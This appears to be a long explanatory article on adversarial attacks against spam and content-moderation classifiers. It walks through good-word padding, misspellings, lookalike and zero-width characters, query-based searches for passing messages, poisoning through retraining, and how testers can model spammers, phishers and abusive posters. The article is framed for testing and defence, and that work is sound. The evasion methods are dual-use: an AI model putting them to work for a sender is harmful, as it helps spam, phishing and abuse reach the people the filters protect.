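# Adversarial text attacks on spam and content filters: how they work, how to test for them and how to defend

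## How a text filter scores a message

A spam filter decides whether an incoming email reaches the inbox. A moderation filter makes the same kind of decision about comments, posts and chat messages. Most of these filters contain a classifier, a model that has learned from messages labelled by people how to score a new one. An adversarial text attack changes a message to shift this score while keeping its meaning the same to a human reader. The change may be an extra word, a misspelling, a letter swapped for a lookalike from another alphabet, or text hidden where only software will find it.

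Spammers were disguising words before filters used classifiers. Early products searched for words such as "Viagra" and "unsubscribe", and spammers soon wrote "V1agra" and "un$ubscribe" instead, according to MCPmag's *Understanding Bayesian Analysis* (2003). *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (Sahami, Dumais and colleagues, 1998) replaced hand-written rules with a classifier trained on sorted mail. *An Experimental Comparison of Naive Bayesian and Keyword-Based Anti-Spam Filtering* (Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues, 2000) compared a classifier of that type with the 58 keyword patterns built into Microsoft Outlook 2000. In a collection of 1,099 messages, the patterns caught 53% of the spam and the classifier caught 84%. About 95% of the messages each method flagged were spam. The approach reached a wide public after Graham reported in *A Plan for Spam* (2002) that his filter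 missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and blocked no legitimate mail. Rule-based filters also added classifiers, and *Email Spam Filtering* (Cormack, 2008) describes SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter, as a hybrid of the two. Filters have since added neural networks and language models. The current documentation of Rspamd, another open-source filter, lists a neural network and an optional GPT module alongside a Bayesian classifier.

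### From raw source to tokens

An email arrives as source text, with headers that record the sender and the route, followed by one or more body parts. The body parts are often in HTML and often in an unreadable encoding such as base64. The filter first parses the source into headers, text, links and attachments, then extracts the text. Apache SpamAssassin decodes the body, renders HTML into plain text, collapses every run of spaces and line breaks within a paragraph into one space, and puts the subject line at the top as the first paragraph. It also keeps a second version, decoded but with the HTML intact, for rules that examine the markup. The recipient reads a third version, displayed by a mail program. A sender can use differences between these versions to show one text to the recipient and another to the classifier.

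The tokeniser cuts the extracted text into units called tokens. In Graham's first filter, a token was any unbroken run of letters, digits, dashes, apostrophes and dollar signs, and capitals made no difference. Many systems process the text more heavily. Vakanski's 2023 lecture on adversarial machine learning, *AML in Cybersecurity*, describes tokenisers that strip punctuation, drop common words such as "the" and "is", and reduce "bought" to "buy".

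Each token then gets a number. Androutsopoulos and colleagues published their mail in this form to protect the correspondents' privacy. The subject line "Get rich now!" became 1 2 3 4, and the body "Click here to get rich! Try it now!" became 5 6 7 1 2 4 8 9 3 4. A simple classifier works from input much like this. The number 2 doesn't reflect the spelling of "rich", so if the sender had typed "r1ch", the tokeniser would have assigned it a new, unrelated number.

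Small changes in how a filter splits text into tokens change scores considerably. In *Better Bayesian Filtering*, Graham (2003) began to preserve capitals and exclamation marks and to tag tokens from the subject line. Under his old rules, "free" had a single spam probability of 0.76. Under the new ones, lower-case "free" in the body had a probability of 0.65 and "FREE" in the subject had 0.9999. The vocabulary grew from about 23,000 tokens to about 187,000, which left fewer examples of each token to learn from. The new filter also blocked a genuine message from someone in Egypt who wrote entirely in capitals, an error the cruder tokeniser would have avoided.

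The tokens supply the classifier's features, which are the properties of a message that affect its score. The simplest scheme, called a bag of words, records which tokens occur, or how often, but ignores their order, so "Cheap mortgage now" and "Now mortgage cheap" look identical. Some filters add pairs of neighbouring words. In Vakanski's example, "play" is neutral but "play lotto" is more suggestive of spam. Sahami and colleagues added about 35 hand-picked phrases and 20 features unrelated to wording, such as whether the sender's address ended in .edu. Of the messages their classifier labelled junk, 97.1% were junk when it used words alone and 100% when it used all the features, though on a test set of only 251 messages.

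### The score as a sum

Naive Bayes, the classifier in most of these early filters, compares how common each word is in spam with how common it is in ham (legitimate mail). It uses this comparison to estimate the odds that a message is spam given its words w₁ to wₙ. Bayes' theorem expresses these odds as the product of two factors. The first is the ratio of spam to ham in the mail stream, which gives the odds before the filter examines the message. The second is the probability of this exact text among spam divided by its probability among ham.

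Nobody can estimate that second factor directly, since almost every message is new. The naive step is to pretend that within spam, and again within ham, words turn up independently of one another. The probability of the whole message is then the product of the probabilities of its words, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log [P(spam | w₁…wₙ) / P(ham | w₁…wₙ)] = log [P(spam) / P(ham)] + Σ log [P(wᵢ | spam) / P(wᵢ | ham)]

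Every term after the first is a fixed weight for one word. The weight is positive for a word more common in spam, negative for one more common in ham, and zero for one equally common in both. As Lowd and Meek point out in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, the classifier therefore amounts to a long table of weights and a threshold. In their experiments, which used half a million messages from Hotmail users, the table had just under 290,000 entries.

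The independence assumption is false. "Mortgage" and "refinance" often appear in the same message, so the sum counts what is mostly one piece of evidence twice. Sahami and colleagues therefore put little faith in the exact probabilities their classifier produced, though they found its classifications useful. Logistic regression, another common method, uses the same sum but fits all the weights jointly to classify the training messages as correctly as possible. Goodman and Yih (2006) convert the resulting sum s into a probability between 0 and 1 with the logistic function, eˢ / (1 + eˢ). Both methods have the same weakness for an attacker to exploit, which is that each word contributes to the sum regardless of the other words in the message.

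Vakanski reproduces an example of an invented filter from the computer scientist Daniel Lowd. The filter gives "cheap" a weight of +1.0 and "mortgage" a weight of +1.5, and it blocks any message that scores above 1.0. If "now" has a weight of zero, and spam and ham arrive in equal numbers so that the first term of the sum is also zero, "Cheap mortgage now" scores 1.0 + 1.5 = 2.5 and the filter blocks it. If the weights are natural logarithms, "mortgage" is about 4.5 times as common in spam as in ham, and a score of 2.5 means the odds that the message is spam are about 12 to 1, a probability of 92%.

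Now let "Eugene" and "Oregon", words that turn up in this recipient's ordinary mail, weigh −1.0 each.

| Message | Sum | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap mortgage now | 1.0 + 1.5 = 2.5 | blocked |
| Cheap mortgage now Eugene | 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 | blocked |
| Cheap mortgage now Eugene Oregon | 1.5 − 1.0 = 0.5 | delivered |
| Cheap m0rtgage now | 1.0 + 0 = 1.0 | delivered |

Padding a message with words typical of legitimate mail is called a good word attack. The last row uses a misspelling instead. The table of weights has no entry for "m0rtgage", so the word adds nothing, and the remaining 1.0 does not exceed the threshold. Ignoring unknown words is the textbook treatment, as in the derivation in Stanford NLP's *Linear versus nonlinear classifiers*, which counts only tokens in the vocabulary. Graham instead gave any word new to his filter a spam probability of 0.4, reasoning that spam words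 tend to be all too familiar. In the invented filter, that would be a weight of about −0.4, which would lower the message's score to about 0.6. The advantage lasts only until the filter learns the new spelling. Graham observed that an obfuscated word soon becomes stronger evidence of spam than the plain one, because nobody writes it in legitimate mail.

The same sum can misclassify a message with no attacker involved. One spam message got past Graham's filter because it happened to contain "perl", "python", "tcl" and "scripting", words from his programming work that outweighed "guarantee" and "prices".

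### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

A false positive is a legitimate message that the filter blocks, and a false negative is a spam or abusive message that it lets through. The false positive rate is the share of all legitimate messages that the filter blocks, and the false negative rate is the share of all spam or abusive messages that it lets through. Measuring either rate accurately requires correct labels, but people make mistakes when they label messages. Cormack cites a 3% error rate among Hotmail users who sorted a sample of their own mail.

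Raising the threshold blocks fewer good messages but lets through more spam. The best setting depends on how harmful each error is. Androutsopoulos and colleagues show that if blocking one good message is as bad as letting through λ spams, the filter should block only when the odds of spam exceed λ, which is the same as a spam probability above λ / (1 + λ). They used λ = 999 for a filter that deletes what it blocks, and λ = 9 for one that returns the message and invites the sender to try another address. On the logarithmic scale, those thresholds are 6.9 and 2.2. "Cheap mortgage now" scores 2.5, so a filter would block it at λ = 9 but let it through unaltered at λ = 999. At λ = 999, both of the real filters, the classifier and the Outlook patterns, did worse than no filter because neither eliminated false positives.

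Raising the threshold to protect good mail also makes the filter easier to evade. At a threshold of 2.2, a sender has to lower the invented message's score by only 0.3, compared with 1.5 at the original threshold of 1.0. Lowd and Meek ran their experiments at a false positive rate of 10%, and when they briefly tried 5%, they found the filters more vulnerable to added words.

A working mail filter seldom relies on its text classifier alone. Rspamd's documentation gives the example of a message that scores 3.0 points for failed checks on the sender's identity, 2.0 for a blocklisted sending address, 5.0 for a link to a blocklisted domain, 1.5 for a subject line in capitals and 3.38 from the Bayesian classifier, for a total of 14.88. By default, Rspamd marks a message as spam from 6 points and rejects it from 15. If the sender fooled the classifier completely, it would contribute its full −3.0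 for ham, but the message would still score 8.5 and go to the junk folder. Apache SpamAssassin's *Adjusting Rule Scores* describes the same additive design, with a default threshold of 5.0. Testing a classifier on its own can therefore exaggerate how much spam would reach the inbox, at least for mail whose sender and links already look bad.

### Neural classifiers

A table of weights gives "cheap" the same value in every context. A neural classifier instead looks up a vector for each token, a list of often several hundred numbers. Training has adjusted these vectors so that words with similar uses, such as "mortgage" and "loan", have similar vectors. In a Transformer, the network design behind current language models, successive layers then recompute each token's vector from those around it, so "cheap" starts with the same vector in "cheap mortgage" and "a cheap joke" but ends with a different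 one in each. The network typically condenses the result into a single vector for the whole message, and a last set of weights turns that vector into a score. The filter then compares the score with a threshold, just as it would with a table of weights.

The effect of a single edit does change, because "Oregon" no longer has a fixed value of −1.0. It might lower the score of one message and raise that of another, and its position may matter too. A sender cannot simply read good words off a list of weights and must instead search for a rewording that brings the score under the threshold. Such a rewording may exist, since the score still depends on the tokens.

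Neural classifiers also handle unfamiliar spellings differently from the invented filter, which ignores them. Most neural classifiers split text into subword tokens, pieces of words that a program has selected because they recur often in a large body of text. A common word such as "mortgage" may be a single token, while "m0rtgage" might break into "m", "0", "rt" and "gage". The classifier then receives four fragments whose vectors it learned mostly from other words. Whether it can still recognize the word depends on its training and on the rest of the sentence.

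Moderation filters work the same way as spam filters but use the labels "abusive" and "acceptable" instead of "spam" and "ham". They are about as old as spam classifiers. Sahami and colleagues mention a 1997 system for detecting "flames", or hostile messages. A short comment usually provides less supporting evidence than an email with its headers, so its classification depends more on the words.

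### Evasion, poisoning and the human reader

All the alterations so far are evasion attacks, in which the sender changes the message and the classifier stays the same. The obvious defense is to retrain the filter. In Lowd's example, retraining raises "cheap" to 1.5 and "mortgage" to 2.0 and weakens "Eugene" and "Oregon" to −0.5 each, which brings the padded message's score back to 2.5. But retraining also makes poisoning attacks possible, in which the attacker tampers with the data the filter will next be trained on. Vakanski describes an attack on SpamBayes, an open-source Bayesian filter, in which the attacker sends spam stuffed with a very large set of words. These messages don't have to reach an inbox. The filter correctly learns that they are spam, raises the weight of every word in them, and starts to block legitimate mail.

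Evasion is more demanding because the altered message must score at or below the threshold and still convey the original meaning to the person who opens it. In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, Wittel and Wu count the second requirement among the spammer's main obstacles. Either requirement is easy to meet alone. For example, deleting "cheap" and "mortgage" gets the message past the invented filter, but the message then no longer advertises mortgages.

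A spam message reworded to pass a filter may keep only part of its original effect. Graham expected filters to push spammers towards sending a bland sentence and a link, and he received such a message in the winter of 2002–03. The sender claimed to have finally finished a homepage and asked him to take a look. The message passed his filter, and the link led to an advertisement for a pornographic site. Graham guessed that few recipients would follow such a link, since otherwise every spammer would already be writing that way.

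## Deciding which attacker to plan for

The spammer who wrote to Graham about a new homepage probably knew nothing about his filter. Someone with the invented filter's table of weights could look up "Eugene" and "Oregon". A filter may stop nearly everything the first sender tries and still fail against the second, so a test result means little unless the tester says which attacker they assumed. Security researchers call a description of the assumed attacker a threat model. The taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST (2025) sorts attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For a text filter, the tester has to decide what the sender knows, how many test messages they can send, what they may change and what must survive the change.

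### Knowledge, queries and permitted changes

In a white-box attack, the sender has the classifier's internals, including its weights. In a black-box attack, the sender has only its output, which may be just a verdict or a score that shows whether each small edit helps. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, 2021) puts attacks that use scores in a separate "gray-box" class. Some services fall between a verdict and a detailed score. Two of the commercial spam checkers tested in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (Salman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) return only whole-number scores, one from 0 to 10 and the other from 0 to 6.

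A query is a test message that an attacker sends to see the filter's verdict or score. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) points out that a spammer targeting a public mail service can open a dummy account there and send queries to it. A sender who can't observe any output has to tune the message on a substitute filter and hope that it also passes the real one. This is called a transfer attack, and it needs no queries to the real filter but succeeds less often.

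The permitted changes need equally exact rules. Salman and colleagues let their simulated attacker alter only words from a list of the 500 most frequent spam keywords, by at most one character each, and never a link, email address or phone number. A scam text with the wrong phone number earns nothing, even if it evades the filter. They also checked that the alterations survive delivery by sending ten messages of each type between real phones over SMS and its successor RCS. Lookalike letters and zero-width characters, which take up no visible space, arrived intact. The sending app corrupted the control characters that reverse the direction of text, so the researchers dropped that attack from their threat model. Software can check whether a link is unchanged, but a person has to judge whether an altered insult is still insulting.

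### The sender's best move against a known filter

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modelled spam filtering as a game between a sender and a filter's builder. The sender gains something when spam is delivered and pays a cost for every feature changed. They choose a strategy A, which turns each original spam message x into a version A(x), to maximise their average gain:

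Σ P(x, y) [u(C(A(x)), y) − W(x, A(x))]

P(x, y) is the probability of a message x whose true label is y, C is the filter's verdict, u is what that verdict is worth to the sender, and W is the total cost of the changes. Legitimate mail stays as it is. The filter's builder chooses C to maximise a similar sum, Σ P(x, y) v(C(A(x)), y), where v is the value of each verdict to the builder. (The full version also subtracts the cost of measuring features, which is negligible for email.)

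Against a naive Bayes filter, the sender should make the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the score down to the threshold, provided it costs less than delivery is worth. To pass the invented filter, "Cheap mortgage now" has to lose 1.5 points. Suppose each added word costs 1, while writing "m0rtgage" costs 3 because it puts off some buyers. Adding "Eugene" and "Oregon" is then better, at a total cost of 2. If the misspelling cost only 1, the sender would prefer it. If delivery were worth only 0.50, they would leave the message unchanged.

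The builder then works out which original messages this sender would have turned into the one that has just arrived, and adds up their probabilities:

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), over all x for which A(x) = x′

"Cheap mortgage now Eugene Oregon" therefore inherits the probability of "Cheap mortgage now" and looks much more like spam than its words alone suggest. Dalvi and colleagues tested the method on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spams. An ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the spams before they were altered, and all 481 once the simulated sender could add up to 20 words to each. The filter built to expect this sender missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. Synonym replacement was harder to counter, with the ordinary filter missing 408 spams and the new one missing 164.

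These results depend on the sender behaving as expected. A sender who always makes the best move would never send "Cheap mortgage now" unaltered when disguising it is so easy. The formula therefore gives that text a probability of zero among spam, and the filter would deliver it. Dalvi and colleagues noticed a benefit of this effect, as some legitimate messages the ordinary filter had blocked now got through. But many spammers are lazy, and in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue from real-world evidence that actual attackers use simple tactics. Anyone who hardens a filter against a clever sender should test it again on plain spam.

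The model also assumes that the sender knows the whole trained classifier and that each side knows the other's costs. Dalvi and colleagues conceded that the players are unlikely to know all these parameters, but thought rough guesses were plausible. That seems right for what a spammer earns from a delivered message, but less so for thousands of word weights. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic and asked how much a sender could find out by experiment.

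### Finding a cheap passing message through queries

Their sender knows which features the filter uses but not the weights. They have one message that the filter blocks and one that it delivers, and can ask for the verdict on any other. They also have an ideal message xᵃ, the best sales pitch, and every departure from it has a cost:

a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|

Here xᵢ is the value of feature i, and aᵢ is the cost of changing it by one unit. The sender needs only a delivered message whose cost is within some factor k of the minimum, not a full model of the filter. Lowd and Meek call this task adversarial classifier reverse engineering, or ACRE. They call a family of filters "ACRE k-learnable" if the number of queries needed to find such a message is at most polynomial in the number of features and the length of the descriptions of the filter and the two starting messages.

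For linear classifiers with continuous features, they prove that the sender can get within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum cost, for any ε above zero. The sender first turns the blocked message into the delivered one, one feature at a time. At some point the verdict must flip, which reveals a feature that affects it. By repeatedly halving the change to that feature, the sender finds a message just on the delivered side of the threshold, and from there moves each other feature until the verdict flips again. If a message sits 0.3 below the invented filter's threshold, raising "cheap" by 0.3 reaches the threshold, but raising "mortgage" by 0.2 is enough, so "mortgage" must weigh 1.5 times as much. Finally, the sender returns to the ideal message and changes only the feature with the largest weight relative to its cost, because lowering the score by the same amount through any other feature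 would cost more. The proof allows features to take any value, but a real message can't mention "mortgage" fewer than zero times.

Many spam filters use Boolean features, which record only whether a word is present. With these filters, it can be very hard for a sender to discover whether a word matters. A word with a tiny weight changes the verdict only if the weights of the other words in the message add up almost exactly to the threshold. Lowd and Meek show that deciding whether such a combination exists is NP-complete, so no fast general solution is known. They also prove that the sender can still find a message that gets delivered with at most twice the minimum number of changes, if all changes count equally.

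In this method, the sender lists the differences between the delivered message and the ideal one. The sender undoes any unnecessary difference, then tries to replace two changes with a single new one, and stops when neither step works. Suppose the ideal message is "Cheap mortgage now" and the delivered one is "Eugene Oregon", which makes five differences. The sender restores "cheap", "mortgage" and "now", and the message still passes with a score of 0.5. Removing either place name raises the score to 1.5, which is too high, so the sender keeps both for now and tries to replace the pair with one change. Dropping "cheap" fails, but dropping "mortgage" gives a score of exactly 1.0, which passes. The sender has found a message one change from the ideal on the seventh query.

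The factor of two can be proved by contradiction. Suppose that, not counting changes the two messages share, the message with the fewest changes needs m to lower the score by D, and the search has stopped with more than 2m. At least one of those m changes must lower the score by D/m or more. If every pair of the search's changes also lowered it by at least D/m, m pairs would be enough, and the sender would already have undone the rest. So some pair must lower the score by less than D/m. The sender could have replaced that pair with the stronger single change, so the search would not have stopped.

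Giving every word change the same cost is a serious limitation for this purpose, because it treats losing "mortgage" as no worse than adding "Oregon". In their spam experiments, Lowd and Meek assigned a cost of one unit to each word added or obfuscated, so "dropping" a word could mean writing "m0rtgage", which a reader still understands. They expected removing a product's name to have a higher real cost than removing most other words, but the factor-of-two guarantee doesn't cover unequal costs. A tester who uses this method should therefore keep the link and the offer unchanged.

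Lowd and Meek ran the search against two filters trained on their Hotmail data, one using naive Bayes and the other maximum entropy, a form of logistic regression. With a list of 1,000 common English words, the median search took 25,000 queries against naive Bayes and 10,000 against maximum entropy. With 23,000 dictionary words, the medians rose to 261,000 and 119,000, and the longest search took about 6.5 million. The median message needed at most 17% more changes than the minimum, and the worst needed 50% more. But 16% of the naive Bayes runs and 28% of the maximum entropy runs could not start, because swapping words in the body never revealed a feature that affected the filter's decision.

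Nelson and colleagues later showed that for continuous features the sender can search directly for a message that gets past the filter with little change, without first estimating weights. Their method uses fewer queries and also covers some classifiers with curved boundaries. They warned that the theory leaves out obstacles a real sender faces: verdicts may be noisy, the sender may know only some of the features, and every query has to be an actual email, not an arbitrary combination of feature values. Neither paper settles what happens when the filter learns during the search.

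### What queries and changes cost

Whether a search is worth running depends on how many people the resulting message will reach. If a search takes 60,000 queries, a round figure within the range of Lowd and Meek's medians, it adds 0.6% to the number of messages sent in a campaign of ten million. Against a filter guarding 1,000 accounts, the same search takes 60 test messages per possible recipient. The sender may also be unable to test against a private organisation's filter, since outsiders can't usually open an account there, though they may be able to rent the same commercial filter.

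Time also limits how many queries an attacker can make. Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, cite a median phishing campaign length of under 21 hours. An attacker would have to send about 48 queries a minute to make 60,000 in that time. A phisher could test before launch, but the operator might retrain the filter in the meantime.

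Blocked queries usually cost more than delivered ones, because they can get an account suspended. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, write the total as:

cost = (all queries × base cost) + (blocked queries × extra cost of a block)

Debenedetti and colleagues studied image filters, which blocked half or more of the queries in existing attacks. Against a commercial nudity detector, one attack needed 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged. A version designed to avoid flags needed 311 queries, but only 79 were flagged. Meta's published policy restricted an account for a day after seven violations, so they estimated that the first attack would use up 25 accounts and the second 12. If half of 60,000 text queries were blocked under the same rule, the sender would need about 4,300 accounts. Even a few hundred blocked queries are enough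 to alert defenders, according to *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024). A spammer who mails a dummy account faces a milder penalty, because a blocked test may just land in the junk folder and damage the sending address's reputation. Testers should therefore count blocked queries separately, so that readers can apply their own platform's penalties.

The effort an attacker's changes take may matter more than the choice of classifier. Allagan and colleagues tested four classifiers of phishing websites, scoring the effort of each change from 1 if it takes up to a day to 4 if it takes weeks. The classifiers' accuracy ranged from 93% to 97%, but the median effort needed to evade each was 2, which is enough to make one surface feature, such as the site's security certificate, look fully legitimate. If at least half of the detected sites can pass with a single change at the lowest effort score,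 no classifier using the same features can raise the median above that score.

### Three attackers and their tests

The query budgets below are judgements drawn from these costs, not measurements.

| Attacker | Sees | Queries | Must survive | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk spammer | verdicts, through dummy accounts | tens of thousands | the offer and a working link | long search using verdicts only |
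| Targeted phisher | usually nothing | none, or a few | the link or reply address, and a believable pretext | transfer from a substitute filter |
| Abusive poster | verdicts on their own posts | a handful per account | the insult, as its target reads it | a few hand-made alterations per post |

To imitate a bulk spammer, the tester should allow both added words and altered spellings, and record how many queries it took to get each message past the filter. The tester should also resend the successful messages after the filter's next retraining, since a wording that works for only a day may not justify a long search.

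A phisher writing to one finance department gets few attempts, and padding the message with unrelated words could ruin the pretext. To imitate this attacker, the tester can write plausible messages, tune them against a different classifier and submit each one to the real filter once. The share that pass is more informative here than the share that would pass after thousands of queries. If the organisation uses a commercial filter that outsiders can rent, the phisher can query a copy in private, so the tester should also run the many-query search used to imitate a bulk spammer.

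Abusive posters have little text to alter and may lose their accounts after several blocked posts. They can still learn from one another, so a spelling that one person discovers may soon appear in many posts. A suitable test gives each simulated poster only a few attempts but passes successful spellings on to the next poster. People who know the community's slang should then judge whether the target would still recognise the insult.

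## Testing against added words, visible and hidden

Added words are the simplest alteration to test because they leave the sales pitch intact. In the invented filter, adding "Eugene" and "Oregon", weighted −1.0 each, lowered the score of "Cheap mortgage now" from 2.5 to 0.5. A real filter has hundreds of thousands of weights, most of them tiny, and the sender usually can't see any of them. Lowd and Meek measured how many words a sender needs under those conditions in *Good Word Attacks*.

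### How many words it takes

They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail volunteers had labelled before May 2004, then tested both on 10,000 messages that other users received in the first week of May. The filters used header features as well as the words in the subject and body. When both were set to block 10% of legitimate mail, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than the naive Bayes filter.

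To compare the two, Lowd and Meek rescaled each filter's weights so that the median blocked spam scored 1 above the threshold. Adding words whose weights total −1 then gets half of the blocked spam delivered. If "Cheap mortgage now" were the invented filter's median spam, its score would go from 1.5 above the threshold to 1 above it, and "Eugene" would have a weight of −0.67, so the sender would need two such words.

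In a passive attack, the sender guesses which words to add without querying the filter. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam. The average dictionary word had a slightly positive weight in both filters, and adding 132 of them would have pushed a message one unit further over the naive Bayes threshold. By 2004 most email was spam, and much of it already contained random words, so an unusual word was more likely to come from spam than from a friend. Guillion and Graham-Cumming (2006) point out in *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* that people writing ordinary mail also use a narrower vocabulary.

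Lowd and Meek estimated that a sender would need between 845 and 2,110 common words to get spam past a filter, using the most frequent words from Reuters news articles, written English, spoken English or Usenet posts. Far fewer words were needed if they were common in one of these collections but rare in archived spam, because naive Bayes calculates its weights from much the same ratio of frequencies. With Reuters articles as the source, 112 words were enough against naive Bayes, and with Usenet posts, 149 were enough against maximum entropy. A sender who didn't know which filter they faced could easily choose the wrong list, since the Reuters list needed 735 words against maximum entropy, the worst result of the four collections. All these figures are projections from the typical weight of a word on each list, not counts of delivered messages.

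In an active attack, the sender queries the filter while changing a delivered message one word at a time until it is blocked. The last two versions differ by one word and usually lie close to the threshold, one on each side. In the First-N search, the sender then adds each dictionary word in turn to the blocked version. Any word that gets it delivered must have a negative weight, and the search stops after finding n such words.

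The invented filter shows how this can fail. Suppose the sender starts from "Eugene Oregon", removes both names and begins adding the words of the pitch. If "mortgage" goes in first, the message scores 1.5 and the filter marks it as spam. Adding "Eugene" lowers the score to 0.5, so the message passes and the sender learns that "Eugene" is a good word. If "cheap" goes in first, the message scores 1.0 and still passes. Adding "mortgage" then raises the score to 2.5, and neither place name alone can lower it enough for the message to pass. Lowd and Meek found such failures rare in filters with many features, and the sender can start again from another pair.

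The Best-N search looks for the strongest good words. The sender also collects spammy words by adding dictionary words to the delivered message of the pair, then uses them to offset the good words in the blocked message. Suppose the blocked message scores 1.1, "meeting" weighs −0.3 and "Eugene" weighs −1.0. Either word gets the message delivered. After the sender adds a spammy word worth +0.5, the message scores 1.6, and only "Eugene" still brings it under the threshold. Repeating this with other spammy words gradually separates the strong good words from the weak ones.

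Lowd and Meek ran each search 100 times against each filter with a dictionary of 23,000 words. The table shows how many added words it takes to get half of the blocked spam delivered, with the number of queries in brackets.

| Attack | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Passive, best word list | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First-N | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Best-N | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

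Maximum entropy, the more accurate filter, was much easier to beat once the sender could query it. Naive Bayes calculates each weight from one word's own counts in spam and ham, which kept its strongest good word at −0.13. Maximum entropy fits all the weights together and can rely heavily on a few words that separate the training messages well. Its strongest good word had a weight of −0.63, so adding that word alone provided almost two-thirds of the score reduction needed to get the median spam past the filter. Guessing words didn't reveal this difference because the average good word was about equally strong in both filters.

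Lowd and Meek also trained a maximum entropy filter with a stricter penalty on large weights. Each attack then needed 60% to 100% more words, but the filter was still easier to beat than naive Bayes. Lowd and Meek expected an even stricter penalty to reduce accuracy on ordinary mail. A filter that makes fewer errors than another on unaltered mail therefore won't necessarily resist padding better.

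If a filter adds up weights and counts each word once, an operator who can read the weights can find the exact minimum number of added words that gets a blocked message through, without a search. The operator sorts the good words from strongest to weakest and adds them to the message until its score reaches the threshold. Vakanski describes a white-box attack of this type that Biggio and colleagues (2014) used on two linear spam classifiers. The minimum is the worst case, and a First-N search shows how close an outsider could get to it with a few thousand queries.

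### What retraining restored

Lowd and Meek then tested whether retraining would help. They split their test messages into two sets of 5,000. In one set, they padded each spam message with random words from a list of 1,000 good words, adding one at a time until the filter delivered the message. If 100 words weren't enough, they left the message unaltered. They retrained each filter on its original data plus the padded set, which they duplicated to give it more influence, and tested it on the other set.

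Before retraining, naive Bayes blocked 63% less spam when the spam was padded with words from the First-N search, and 87% less when the words came from Best-N. Maximum entropy blocked over 99% less with either list. After retraining, the amount of padded spam each filter blocked was within 1.5% of the amount of unpadded spam it had originally blocked, and slightly higher in three of the four tests.

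The simulated sender, however, kept using the old word list. A real sender could run the search again on the retrained filter, and the experiment doesn't show how much longer the second list would have to be. Lowd and Meek assumed, and hoped, that operators could retrain faster than spammers could find new words. They also chose the number of duplicates that gave the best results on test data, so the reported results are probably slightly too good. They saw less promise in giving deliberately inconsistent verdicts, because a sender can repeat each query and average the answers.

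Anyone repeating this test should check legitimate mail as well as spam, because retraining on padded spam can poison the filter so that it blocks more legitimate mail. In *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004) added about 100 common English words to every spam message in a public collection and trained a naive Bayes filter on the result. The filter caught all the spam, but the share of blocked messages that were spam fell from 85% to 67%.

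### The dispute over personal filters

Lowd and Meek's filters applied one set of weights to every Hotmail user. Many Bayesian filters of the period instead learned from one person's mail, and Graham argued in December 2002 that this protected them. The words that most strongly mark a person's mail as legitimate are friends' names and the vocabulary of their work, and he thought spammers had no way to learn these. Graham-Cumming (2006) observed in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* that companies took positions on padding that suited their products. Postini and Cloudmark, which sold other kinds of filter, said padding fooled Bayesian ones, while Process Software, which sold a Bayesian filter, said it had little effect.

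Wittel and Wu tested two filters, SpamBayes and CRM114, in 2004. They took a very short spam advertising a spyware remover and added between 10 and 400 words, generating 1,000 variants at each length. CRM114 caught all of them. Adding common words even tended to raise the message's spam score, possibly because some of the resulting word sequences matched ones from spam.

SpamBayes did worse. It classifies mail as spam, ham or unsure. Adding 50 common words moved 984 of the 1,000 variants to unsure and none to ham. With 100 common words, 943 variants became ham. Random dictionary words also worked, though the sender needed about four times as many. Graham-Cumming later wrote that 50 words were enough to get a spam past SpamBayes, which is true only if "unsure" counts as delivered. A tester has to decide whether it does before starting, since some systems put uncertain mail in the inbox and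 others hold it for review.

The result surprised people who worked on SpamBayes, and they discussed it on the developers' mailing list in a thread titled *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*. Pitt (2004) suspected that 3,000 legitimate messages from a public collection contained many more common words than one user's mail would. Meyer (2004) objected to training on legitimate mail and spam from different sources, to a test message with almost no headers, and to a list of "common" words that Wittel and Wu had stripped of spammy words. Meyer then reran the test, first with public mail and then with his own.

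| Training mail | 50 words added | 100 words added | 400 words added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wittel and Wu, public | 0 ham, 984 unsure | 943 ham, 57 unsure | 1,000 ham, 0 unsure |
| Meyer, public | 319 ham, 674 unsure | 781 ham, 219 unsure | 975 ham, 25 unsure |
| Meyer, his own | 0 ham, 343 unsure | 0 ham, 495 unsure | 0 ham, 827 unsure |

When the filter was trained on public mail, 50 added words were enough for the attack to succeed, fewer than Wittel and Wu had reported. When it was trained on Meyer's own mail, it never classified the message as ham, even under two other training methods. Under those methods, adding more than about 100 words made the message look more like spam again. The base message and word list were the same throughout, so the difference came from the training mail. One mailbox is weak evidence about other people's, but the result fits both sides of the dispute. Common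 words work much better against a filter trained on many people's mail than against one trained on a single person's. Even the personal filter left Meyer with hundreds of messages marked "unsure" to sort by hand.

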